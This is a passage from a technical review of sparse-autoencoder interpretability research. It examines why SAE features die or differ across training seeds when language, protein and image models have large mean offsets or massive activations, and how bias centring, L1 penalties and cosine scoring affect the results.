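Some features also die as the TopK threshold falls, because the activations of the selected features shrink and those that drop below zero become dead-by-ReLU. At $\gamma = 14$, the share of dead-by-TopK features fell by 52 percentage points in this phase, while the share of dead-by-ReLU features rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the first share fell by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total hardly changed. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the first fell by 79 points and the second rose by 76.

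The bias learned the mean more slowly at higher $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Share of the mean that the bias had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | About 99% after 200,000 steps |
| About 20 | About 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

In the last group, 75–90% of features were still dead at the end.

One reason is that a step of the same size changes a feature's pre-activation much more when it is applied to an encoder weight than to a bias. If a coordinate is always about 1,000, changing a feature's weight for it by 0.001 changes the pre-activation by 1, while changing a bias by 0.001 changes it by at most 0.001. The features therefore learn the mean first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct. In a run at $\gamma = 20$ where only the bias could learn, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had reached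 only 87% after a million.

Recovery therefore depends on the length of the mean itself, not only on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both start with about 98% of features dead. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead and ESM3 had 83%. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 mentioned earlier is probably lower because that comparison used auxiliary losses.)

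Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step, so the bias takes many steps to reach a large mean. Even if AlphaFold3's mean were spread evenly over its 384 coordinates, each coordinate would be about 4,100. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the experiments on real models, the bias would need roughly 4 million steps to reach that value, but a standard run had only 100,000.

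If so, dividing all activations by a constant should speed up recovery without changing how many features start out dead. Gao and colleagues noted that the bias's learning rate should in theory grow with the magnitude of the data, but found that scaling it made little difference in practice. They may not have tested this well, because they rescaled their inputs to length one and started the bias near the centre of the data, where it needed little further adjustment.

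### Why AuxK helps only at moderate severity

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains dead features to predict the SAE's remaining error. In the version Simon and colleagues tested, the dead features pass through ReLU first, so a feature with a negative pre-activation receives no gradient. AuxK also didn't make the SAE learn the bias faster.

AuxK still reduced the number of dead-by-ReLU features at moderate $\gamma$. It gives a gradient to features that are above zero but not selected by TopK, which keeps them from dropping below zero when the TopK threshold falls. Up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, AuxK prevented nearly all of these drops below zero. At a $\gamma$ of 30 it prevented almost none, and most dead-by-ReLU features had been dead from the start. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK lowered the final death rate from about 75% to 25%.

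Gao and colleagues found that AuxK left almost no dead features. This doesn't conflict with its failure at high $\gamma$, because starting their bias near the centre had already removed most of any offset. Their experiments also show that an offset is not the only cause of death. Up to 90% of features died in the runs without countermeasures, which included a GPT-2 SAE with 2 million features. If those runs also started with a centred bias, as in the paper's standard method, an offset can't have killed most of the dead features.

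### Starting the bias at the centre

Setting $b_{\text{dec}}$ to $\mu$ before training turns the pre-activation into $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$, which removes the shift from the start. This lowered the share of features dead at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. In ESM3's middle layer, the share of dead features stayed near zero throughout training.

Simon and colleagues tested whether the additional live features are useful, using 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as found if at least one feature detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

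| Features in the ESM3 SAE | Concepts found, not centred | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE found 100 concepts, while an uncentred SAE four times its size found 73. Much of this difference may come from the number of live features. Only about 1,400 of the 8,192 features in a similar uncentred SAE were alive, so the smaller centred SAE may well have had more. The table is therefore stronger evidence that centring saves capacity than that it improves each feature.

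On synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 40, centring also helped the SAE recover the true directions. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest feature was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

Centring also helps other SAE designs. With JumpReLU, it cut the death rate for the image model DINOv2-L from 62.8% to zero. The death rate also reached zero on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 features were active per token instead of the intended 64. Centring doesn't prevent deaths that training itself causes. In a centred ReLU SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of the features.

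### When the mean is the wrong centre

Massive activations can make the average a bad choice of centre. In the spike data from the previous section, subtracting the mean gives every ordinary token an offset of −23.4. This is small compared with an ordinary part of length 60. If the spikes were ten times as large, the offset would have magnitude 234, about four times the length of the ordinary part.

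Simon and colleagues saw this effect in four of their 19 models, where a few very long vectors made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and a few extreme ones barely move it. These are the shares of features dead at initialization in one layer of each model:

| Model | Not centred | Centred on the mean | Centred on the geometric median |
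|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The choice mattered most in these layers, so the typical difference is smaller. But in both ModernBERT models, which are language models, subtracting the ordinary mean was much worse than subtracting nothing. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default, as Gao and colleagues did.

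### Deaths from low-rank activations

On the DNA model Evo1, Simon and colleagues report in their paper that centring lowered the share of features dead at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and that about 58% were still dead after training. In their plain-language summary for the conference, however, they claim that centring eliminated feature death in every model they tested.

Evo1's activations are low-rank, meaning nearly all their variance lies in a few directions. In the extreme case, every centred vector is a multiple $a$ of a single direction $u$, so $z_i = a\,(w_i\cdot u)$. The $k$ features with the highest $w_i\cdot u$ then have the largest values whenever $a$ is positive, and the $k$ with the lowest have the largest values whenever $a$ is negative. At most $2k$ features ever fire, which is 128 out of 8,192 for $k = 64$. About 98% are dead, even though the mean is zero and every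 feature's $z_i$ is positive half the time.

To test this cause, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across Evo1's principal components. The death rate fell steadily and reached zero before the variances were fully equal. Full whitening left no dead features at initialization in any model.

They measure concentration by the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

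where $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of the variance. It is 1 if one component holds everything and $d$ if all are equal. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of $d$. Their own results suggest that this cut-off is too cautious. Eight of the 19 layers they list fall below it, but in three of those, centring alone left 2.3% of features dead or fewer.

A high $w_1$ on raw activations doesn't imply that features will die this way. In GPT-2, a few very long vectors make $w_1$ high, but TopK selects features separately at each token, so the ordinary parts of the other tokens' activations still determine which features are selected for them. Simon and colleagues remove the effect of vector length by normalising each vector before computing the effective rank, which is 46% of $d$ for a late layer of GPT-2.

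### Evidence for language models

Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features on every language model in their suite. The severe cases were in models of proteins, images and DNA. SAEs for some language models start with many dead features, such as 67.5% in one layer of ModernBERT and 32.7% in one layer of GPT-2, but centring brought both to zero.

Only 87 of the 454 layers came from language models, all of them GPT-2, Pythia or ModernBERT models with fewer than a billion parameters. The suite contains no Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. Delisle and Tan did train SAEs on such models, after subtracting the ordinary mean. On Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5,098 of 14,336 features fired on more than about 0.09% of tokens, compared with 2,962 of 3,072 on GPT-2. The remaining Qwen features aren't necessarily dead, since many could fire less often than that.

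The ordinary mean may be part of the reason. Suppose a share $p$ of tokens has one large value along PC1 and the rest have none. After subtracting the mean, the offset of the ordinary tokens, relative to the spread outside PC1, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}}.$$

For Qwen, where 1.9% of tokens have very long vectors and $w_1$ is 99.888%, $\gamma$ is about 4.2. The TopK formula predicts that more than 90% of features start out dead at that value. For GPT-2, where the corresponding figures are 1.4% and 96.9%, $\gamma$ is only about 0.7. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from Qwen's activations before training, which also removes such an offset, the number of features above the cut-off rose to 7,638. Removing PC1 changes more than the offset, so a better test would be to retrain the Qwen SAE with its bias starting at the geometric median.

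## Why the most important features differ between training runs

Even live features can be hard to rely on, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features. Massive activations make this problem much worse for the features that seem most important to the language model.

### How much two SAEs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only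 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%, and about 35% of the features in one of them had no counterpart in any of eight other runs.

The overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Many features without a counterpart were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses some features that researchers would want to find.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this measure and a looser one that requires only a close match between decoder columns. Delisle and Tan's sharing rate, also a looser measure, is the fraction of features whose decoder column has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder column of an SAE trained from another seed.

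*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each feature reappears in other training runs, using 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

Together, the unstable features spanned a similar subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. This subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the one spanned by the stable features. Different runs may have described the same subspace with different features, just as any two perpendicular axes can describe a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic vectors built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but the features for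 the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Unstable features also seemed to matter little. Removing a random group of them raised GPT-2's loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. We would therefore expect the most important features to be among the most reproducible.

### The top 50 features

Delisle and Tan found the opposite in most of the models they studied. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on the middle layer of ten language models, usually with five seeds per model. They ranked the live features of each SAE by ablation importance, the rise in the model's loss when one feature is set to zero, and checked how many of the top 50 had a match in another run. The table lists nine models in order of $w_1$, PC1's share of the variance, starting with the highest:

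| Model | All live features with a match | Top 50 with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In five of these models, only 4–13% of the top 50 features recur, compared with 47–63% of all live features. (The paper's introduction gives 5–11% for the top 50.) In Llama-3.1-70B, which had only two seeds, 38% of the top 50 and 56% of all live features recur, which is closer to the results for the smaller Llama model.

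The pattern also changes with $w_1$ within a single model. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where 14% and 8% of the top 50 features recur. At the final layer, PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur. This comparison is more convincing than the one between models, because the models also differ in training data and design.

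These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because the inversion affects only the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features have a match, compared with 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of unstable features, so the effect of a few dozen unusual ones would be diluted.

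Massive activations also had less influence in the earlier experiment. Its TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ explained 89% of the variance, whereas in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data an SAE could explain 97% by reconstructing PC1 alone. PC1 therefore probably accounted for much less of the variance in the earlier data, perhaps because the texts were longer.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose an activation vector is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the direction of PC1, with length one, and $a$ is a large positive number. An SAE can rebuild it with one feature that points along $v$ and has activation $a$. But it can also use two features that point partly along $v$ and partly along some perpendicular direction $u$:

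$$a\,v = \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}.$$

The $u$ parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Both solutions stay within a limit of 64 active features, so the TopK loss does not favor either one.

Any direction perpendicular to $v$ can serve as $u$, so there are infinitely many such pairs. If one training run uses $u$ and another uses a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, each feature of the first pair has a cosine of 0.5 with each feature of the second. Both SAEs are perfect, but none of these features match, because a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7.

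Ablation makes such features look very important. Removing the second feature of the pair leaves a reconstruction of $a(v+u)/2$, which is too short along $v$ and has an error of $a/2$ along $u$. Removing both features leaves no error along $u$.

The problem gets worse when the features are less aligned with $v$. If the two features each have a cosine of $c$ with $v$, each needs an activation of $a/(2c)$. At $c = 0.1$ this is $5a$, so removing one feature leaves an error five times as long as the original vector. Using more features reduces the error from removing any one of them, but it can still be large. With 63 equally active features at $c = 0.1$, removing one leaves an error of about $0.16a$. For $a = 3{,}000$, as in the earlier spike data, that is about 480, eight times the length of an ordinary token's vector.

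The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained contain features like these. They measured each feature's alignment, the squared cosine between its decoder column and PC1, and found three groups:

- Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the ordinary rate.
- Features with intermediate alignment almost never recur (0–2.6%). Delisle and Tan call them tiles. Each SAE has between 38 and 106, about 1% of its live features.
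- Features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but half of the ten models have none.

At GPT-2's tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features have an alignment of at least 0.01, compared with about three at ordinary tokens. The number of tiles also depends on $k$, the number of features allowed to fire. In GPT-2, the median number of tiles was 35 with $k = 32$ and 65 with $k = 64$, but only about 70 with $k = 128$. Doubling the number of features in the SAE barely changed the median.

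To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, then removed one part at a time. In GPT-2, removing only the perpendicular part caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, compared with about 1% for the part along PC1. Across nine models, removing only the perpendicular part caused 71% to 107% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

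Normalisation probably explains this difference. When a long vector becomes slightly shorter, the next block's normalisation restores its length, but it doesn't correct the change in direction caused by an error at right angles to the vector.

Removing more features at once can even do less damage. In GPT-2, the loss increases from removing each of the top 50 features separately add up to 4.8. Removing 455 features with above-average alignment together raised the loss by only 2.4, which we would expect if many of their perpendicular parts cancel. The language model depends on PC1, but the ablation score of one tile mostly measures how badly the SAE's reconstruction fails without that tile.

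The tiles also differ from the unstable features in the plane example because the subspace they span can change from run to run. Two pairs built on $u$ and $u'$ share only the direction $v$. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by PC1-aligned features on a scale where 1 means identical. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.36, well above the 0.04 expected by chance but far from identical.

The algebra is exact only for a vector that lies entirely along PC1. In trained SAEs, the tiles are adapted to the other features. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features from random starting weights 40 times. No attempt came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original features reached with the same amount of further training. Different sets of tiles may therefore be equally good only when the rest of the SAE can change with them.

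### Penalising large activations

An L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, breaks the tie between the solutions. The single aligned feature costs $a$, while the pair costs

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,a.$$

Features with a cosine of $c$ incur a penalty of $a/c$, so the penalty is always lowest for a fully aligned feature. If TopK's top features differ between training runs because it has no such penalty, adding one should make the same features recur.

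Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs with the penalty at three strengths $\beta$, using five seeds for each. Content FVU is the fraction of variance outside PC1 that the SAE does not reconstruct.

| $\beta$ | Top 50 with a match | Active features per token | Content FVU | Features with alignment 0.01–0.3 | Share of these with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 65 | 2.7% |
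| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 97 | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 461 | 63.3% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 1,307 | 71.7% |

The strongest penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recur across training runs from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 0.1 raised the share from 10% to 94% without worsening reconstruction. The activations stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the instability comes from the training objective.

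But under the penalty, the number of features with intermediate alignment grew twentyfold, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, even though the simple algebra suggests that one aligned feature should replace the tiles. Different runs did now learn the same intermediate features. The penalty may have kept these features because real vectors contain more than PC1. A vector with 3 units along PC1 and 4 along another direction has an L1 penalty of 7 if it is built from two separate features, but only 5 if it is built from a single feature that points along the whole vector. An L1 penalty therefore favours features that combine PC1 with whatever often occurs alongside it.

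The right strength also depends on the setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, with a fixed data order and a limit on gradient size, $\beta = 0.3$ left only 53 live features, and the SAE reconstructed almost nothing outside PC1.

Other types of SAE differ in whether they penalise the size of activations. The table shows the percentage of top-50 features with a match:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
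|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

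Some TopK values differ from those in the first table, most of all for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because this comparison ranked only the 1,500 most active features of each SAE. ReLU with an L1 penalty gives at least 95% in every model. The three designs without a penalty on the size of activations show the inversion in the models where PC1 is most dominant.

Gated SAEs vary widely, perhaps because their L1 penalty leaves out the path that sets how strongly features fire. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the final activations of GPT-2's Gated SAEs, the share rose from 11% to 98%. A weaker penalty raised the share to 89% when it could change only the parameters that set the strength, but left the share at 10% when it could change only the encoder weights common to both paths. Gated SAEs are also sensitive to tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the original penalty from 7 to 8 increased the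 share from 15% to 77%.

Paulo and Belrose also found that features recur more often with a plain L1 design than with TopK. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, the L1 SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity. Adding a small penalty to the TopK SAEs avoided this loss, probably because TopK still enforces the sparsity, so the penalty only affects which of several about equally accurate solutions training reaches.

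Delisle and Tan also tested whether the starting weights determine which solution the SAE reaches. They trained plain TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with ten seeds, starting one decoder column along PC1 and leaving it free to change. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 5.5% to 68%. This suggests that an SAE can keep a single aligned feature if it starts with one, but rarely reaches that solution from random starting weights. The change also worsened content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165 and reduced live features from 2,864 to 2,106.

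### Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking

Researchers can avoid the tiles in a finished SAE without retraining it. Delisle and Tan excluded all features with an alignment of at least 0.01, which removed only 0.7–3.9% of the live features, and took the 50 most important of the rest. In the nine models of the first table, 77.5–96% of these 50 had a match in another run, well above the rate for all live features.

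The new top features have much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, removing one raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. If the earlier explanation is right, most of that difference was damage from broken cancellation.

A fixed cutoff of 0.01 also excludes some ordinary features in small models. In Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 coordinates, about 2.4% of random directions would exceed it, so over half of the 3.9% of features excluded in that model may be unrelated to PC1. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction would almost never exceed the cutoff.

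Delisle and Tan tested whether the new top features are more useful by using them to change which verb a model prefers. They took sentences after which the model prefers "is" or "are", and paired each with a version in which the subject had changed between singular and plural. They then chose five of the top 50 features and gave them the activations they had in the second version. An edit succeeded if it switched the preferred verb and a similar edit, using activations from a version in which a noun other than the subject had changed, did not.

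No edit using the original top 50 features succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. Doubling the size of the edits raised them further to 49%, 73% and 47%, while edits using the original features still almost never succeeded. In Gemma-2-2B, which has no inversion, about 65% of edits succeeded with either set.

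If most of the original features respond to massive activations, that would explain why they failed. These activations are nearly constant, so copying them from one sentence to another changes very little.

In Pythia-160M, however, success stayed at 0%, even though its top features also became far more reproducible. In a second version of the test, which edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, Pythia-160M rose from about 0% to 16%, but Pythia-6.9B stayed at 0%. Delisle and Tan also tried a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. Excluding the aligned features raised success from 0.4% to 12.3% in GPT-2, but by at most about two percentage points in the other models. The main evidence that reproducible features are better for steering therefore comes from one grammar task.

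### How the measure of importance changes the result

Setting a feature to zero is only one way to measure its importance. Delisle and Tan also replaced each activation with a random value that the same feature had on other text. In one version, the random values included zeros. In the other, they replaced only positive activations, and only with other positive ones. A further method needs no replacement and multiplies each activation by its gradient. The table shows the percentage of top-50 features with a match under each measure:

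| Model | Set to zero | Random value | Random positive value | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 16.0 |

In GPT-2, the inversion disappears when the replacement values keep active features active. The first kind of replacement usually switches a tile off and breaks the cancellation, because features rarely fire and most random values are therefore zero. A random positive value does much less damage if a tile has about the same activation whenever it fires. This is likely in GPT-2, where massive activations occur only at the first token and hardly vary. The high importance of GPT-2's tiles therefore comes from switching one tile off while the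 others stay on, which never happens in normal use. In Pythia-1.4B, the inversion remains even with positive values.

For GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the loss calculation is also enough. This raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 5.5% to 70% for the same SAEs. GPT-2's tiles seem to rank highly mainly because removing one ruins a single prediction in each text. Leaving out the first position would probably help less in Qwen-2.5-7B, where later tokens also have massive activations.

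The Gemma 2 models show no inversion when importance is measured by ablation, but they do with the gradient measure in the last column. By that measure, only 16% of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 features recur, compared with 58% of all its live features. Gemma-2-2B's top features also recur less often than its live features overall.

Massive activations also don't explain seed dependence in general. When Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs without PC1 (a method called PC1 bypass), the top features became reproducible, but the share of all live features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Most features also did not recur in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. That block comes after the early layers in which PC1 becomes dominant, so its output probably contains few massive activations.

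## Features that respond to token size or position

Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the tokens on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sometimes the tokens all have long vectors, or all come first in their texts, but share no word or topic. A feature like this can recur in every training run and still be of little use for understanding what a text says.

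### How a token's length enters the score

Leaving out biases, feature $i$ has the following pre-activation on a token vector $x$, measured from the decoder bias:

$$w_i\cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x$ and the feature's encoder row $w_i$. Suppose the row has length 1. A token whose vector is 60 long and has a cosine of 0.9 with the row scores 54. A token with a massive activation, 3,000 long, scores 150 with a cosine of only 0.05. The long token would come first in the feature's list of examples, although its vector is almost at right angles to the row.

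Under TopK, length has little effect on which features fire, because it multiplies all of a token's scores equally. BatchTopK ranks the scores of all tokens in a batch together, so long tokens can take more than their share of the batch's active features. A random encoder row in 4,096 dimensions typically scores about ±47 on the long token, as it did on the offset of the same length in the earlier example. If the cut-off is 40, about 20% of random rows exceed it. In an SAE with 65,536 features, that is about 13,000 features on one token, as many as 160 tokens would use at an average of 80 each. On the short token, a feature needs a cosine of 0.67 to reach the cut-off, which random rows practically never have.

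This arithmetic applies before training. A trained SAE can reconstruct a long vector with very few features, as BatchTopK SAEs seem to do for the start token, so we can't infer from the arithmetic alone whether tokens with long vectors still take active features from other tokens after training.

### Scoring by cosine

Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the usual score measures a vector's length, which the model does not use because RMSNorm removes it before each block. They swapped either the directions or the lengths of the vectors for random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

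Length still matters indirectly, because the same update from a later block turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 10, at right angles to the vector it is added to, turns a vector of length 60 by about 9° and a vector of length 3,000 by about 0.2°.

Their alternative score lets training decide how much length should count:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos\theta_i + b_{\text{enc},i}.$$

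With $a = 1$, this is the usual score for encoder rows of equal length, and with $a = 0$, the score depends only on direction. At $a = 0.26$, the lengths of 3,000 and 60 in the example contribute factors of 8.0 and 2.9. Without the constants, the long token now scores 0.4 and the short one 2.6.

Using a pure cosine as the activation fails because the SAE still has to rebuild the vector at full length. If no activation can exceed about 1, 80 features with unit-length decoder columns can't produce a vector much longer than 80. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, the vectors are about 407 long. An SAE with this activation explained less than 1% of the variance, and 97% of its features died.

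Naihin and Stambler therefore learn the exponent, either one for all features or a separate one for each. The separate exponents have to be offsets from a shared base. When they were learned independently, training raised the exponents of a few features, which then made up most of the selection, and 83% of the other features received no gradient.

The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. For each of eight classification data sets, a probe uses the single feature that best predicts the label:

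| | Usual score | One exponent | Exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of the best single feature | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Features a language model judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

The gain of about 14 points is far larger than the differences between training seeds. Much of it comes from recognising natural languages and computer code, but the gain is still about 9 points without those tasks. The exception is sentiment, where the usual score is 3.5 points ahead. The typical feature is no easier to interpret than before, so the improvement is that more of the tested concepts have their own feature.

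The exponent started at zero and rose during training, though no feature's exponent ended above 0.5. Naihin and Stambler nevertheless describe training as driving the exponent towards zero. Runs that start at 1 would be a better test of whether training favours direction over size.

### What the other features were doing

To see how the SAEs differ, Naihin and Stambler paired features that pointed in similar directions and fired on similar tokens, and found 8,661 matches. The usual SAE's other 55,789 live features had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When the probes could use only the matched features, the difference in accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 2.0. They conclude that the usual SAE uses most of its capacity to detect length and never learns many of the concepts that the cosine SAE finds.

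"Never learns" is probably too strong. In another experiment, they kept a trained SAE's weights fixed and changed only the score used to read its features, and probing accuracy followed the new score. If a usual SAE probes well once its features are read by cosine, it must already contain many of the useful directions. Length may mostly add noise, since a probe compares a feature's activations across tokens, and those activations vary with length even when the alignment is the same.

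This would also explain why cosine scoring still gains 5 to 7 points under ordinary TopK, where a token's activation norm barely affects which features are selected. Tokens with large norms also produce larger gradients, but there is less evidence that this explains the gap, since reweighting the loss to even out the gradients closed at most 7% of it.

The claim that reconstruction is equally good also needs qualifying. On the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, the usual SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. If that ratio is typical of the quarter, the error is at least 8.5 times as long as the vector, and the squared error is at least 72 times its squared length. Because these vectors are the longest, their average squared length is at least as large as the total variance. Their errors alone would therefore raise the total FVU to about 18, but the reported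 value is 0.23. The length ratio and the FVU were probably calculated on different tokens or averaged differently. In any case, the cosine SAEs reconstructed the longest vectors far better.

The advantage depends on the model. It averaged about 12 points on Qwen3-4B and 5 on Qwen3-1.7B in shorter runs, and 3.4 on Gemma-2-2B. It disappeared in the deep layers of two Pythia models and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information related to length, but they did not test this. They recommend cosine scoring as the default for models with normalisation. The evidence for this is strongest in the larger Qwen3 models.

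### Features for the first token

The effects of vector length and token position are hard to separate when the longest vectors occur at the start of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 features that are partly aligned with PC1 and fire almost only at the first position. Only 3% of these features recur across training seeds.

The first token in these texts is always the same start token, so its vector never changes. The 62 features together rebuild that vector, and each has the same activation whenever it fires there. They take up nearly the whole budget of 64 but indicate only that a text is beginning.

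A tokenizer setting can affect whether a model has features that respond to token size or position. In Gemma-2-2B, the first principal component (PC1) explains 77% of the variance when the tokenizer adds a start token and 9% when it doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, PC1 explains 91% even when the first position is left out, so massive activations must also occur at later tokens. Features that respond to these activations would then seem to be about those tokens instead.

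Even an ordinary word gets the usual extreme values when it comes first, so the features found by giving the model a word alone mostly reflect the first position. Putting a start token or even a random word before it gives a vector much closer to the one the word has in running text. Tokenized SAEs, which have a built-in vector for each vocabulary token, also reconstruct GPT-2's activations better when those vectors come from the second position.

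A feature that is easy to describe can still be an accident of training. Delisle and Tan used one language model to describe features from examples and another to predict from each description where the feature fires. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The 100 features of Llama-3.1-8B with the highest ablation importance scored 0.84, slightly above 0.82 for random features. In GPT-2, the top 100 scored 0.47 and random features scored 0.75. When the describing and predicting models swapped roles, GPT-2's top features rose to 0.67 but stayed below the random ones.

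The start token probably explains the difference between Llama and GPT-2. In Llama, a first-token feature activates on the same special token in every example, which is easy to describe and recognise. GPT-2's texts begin with ordinary words, so the examples for a first-token feature look unrelated. A high score for Llama's top features is therefore no evidence that they correspond to separate concepts.

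### Training an SAE only on long vectors

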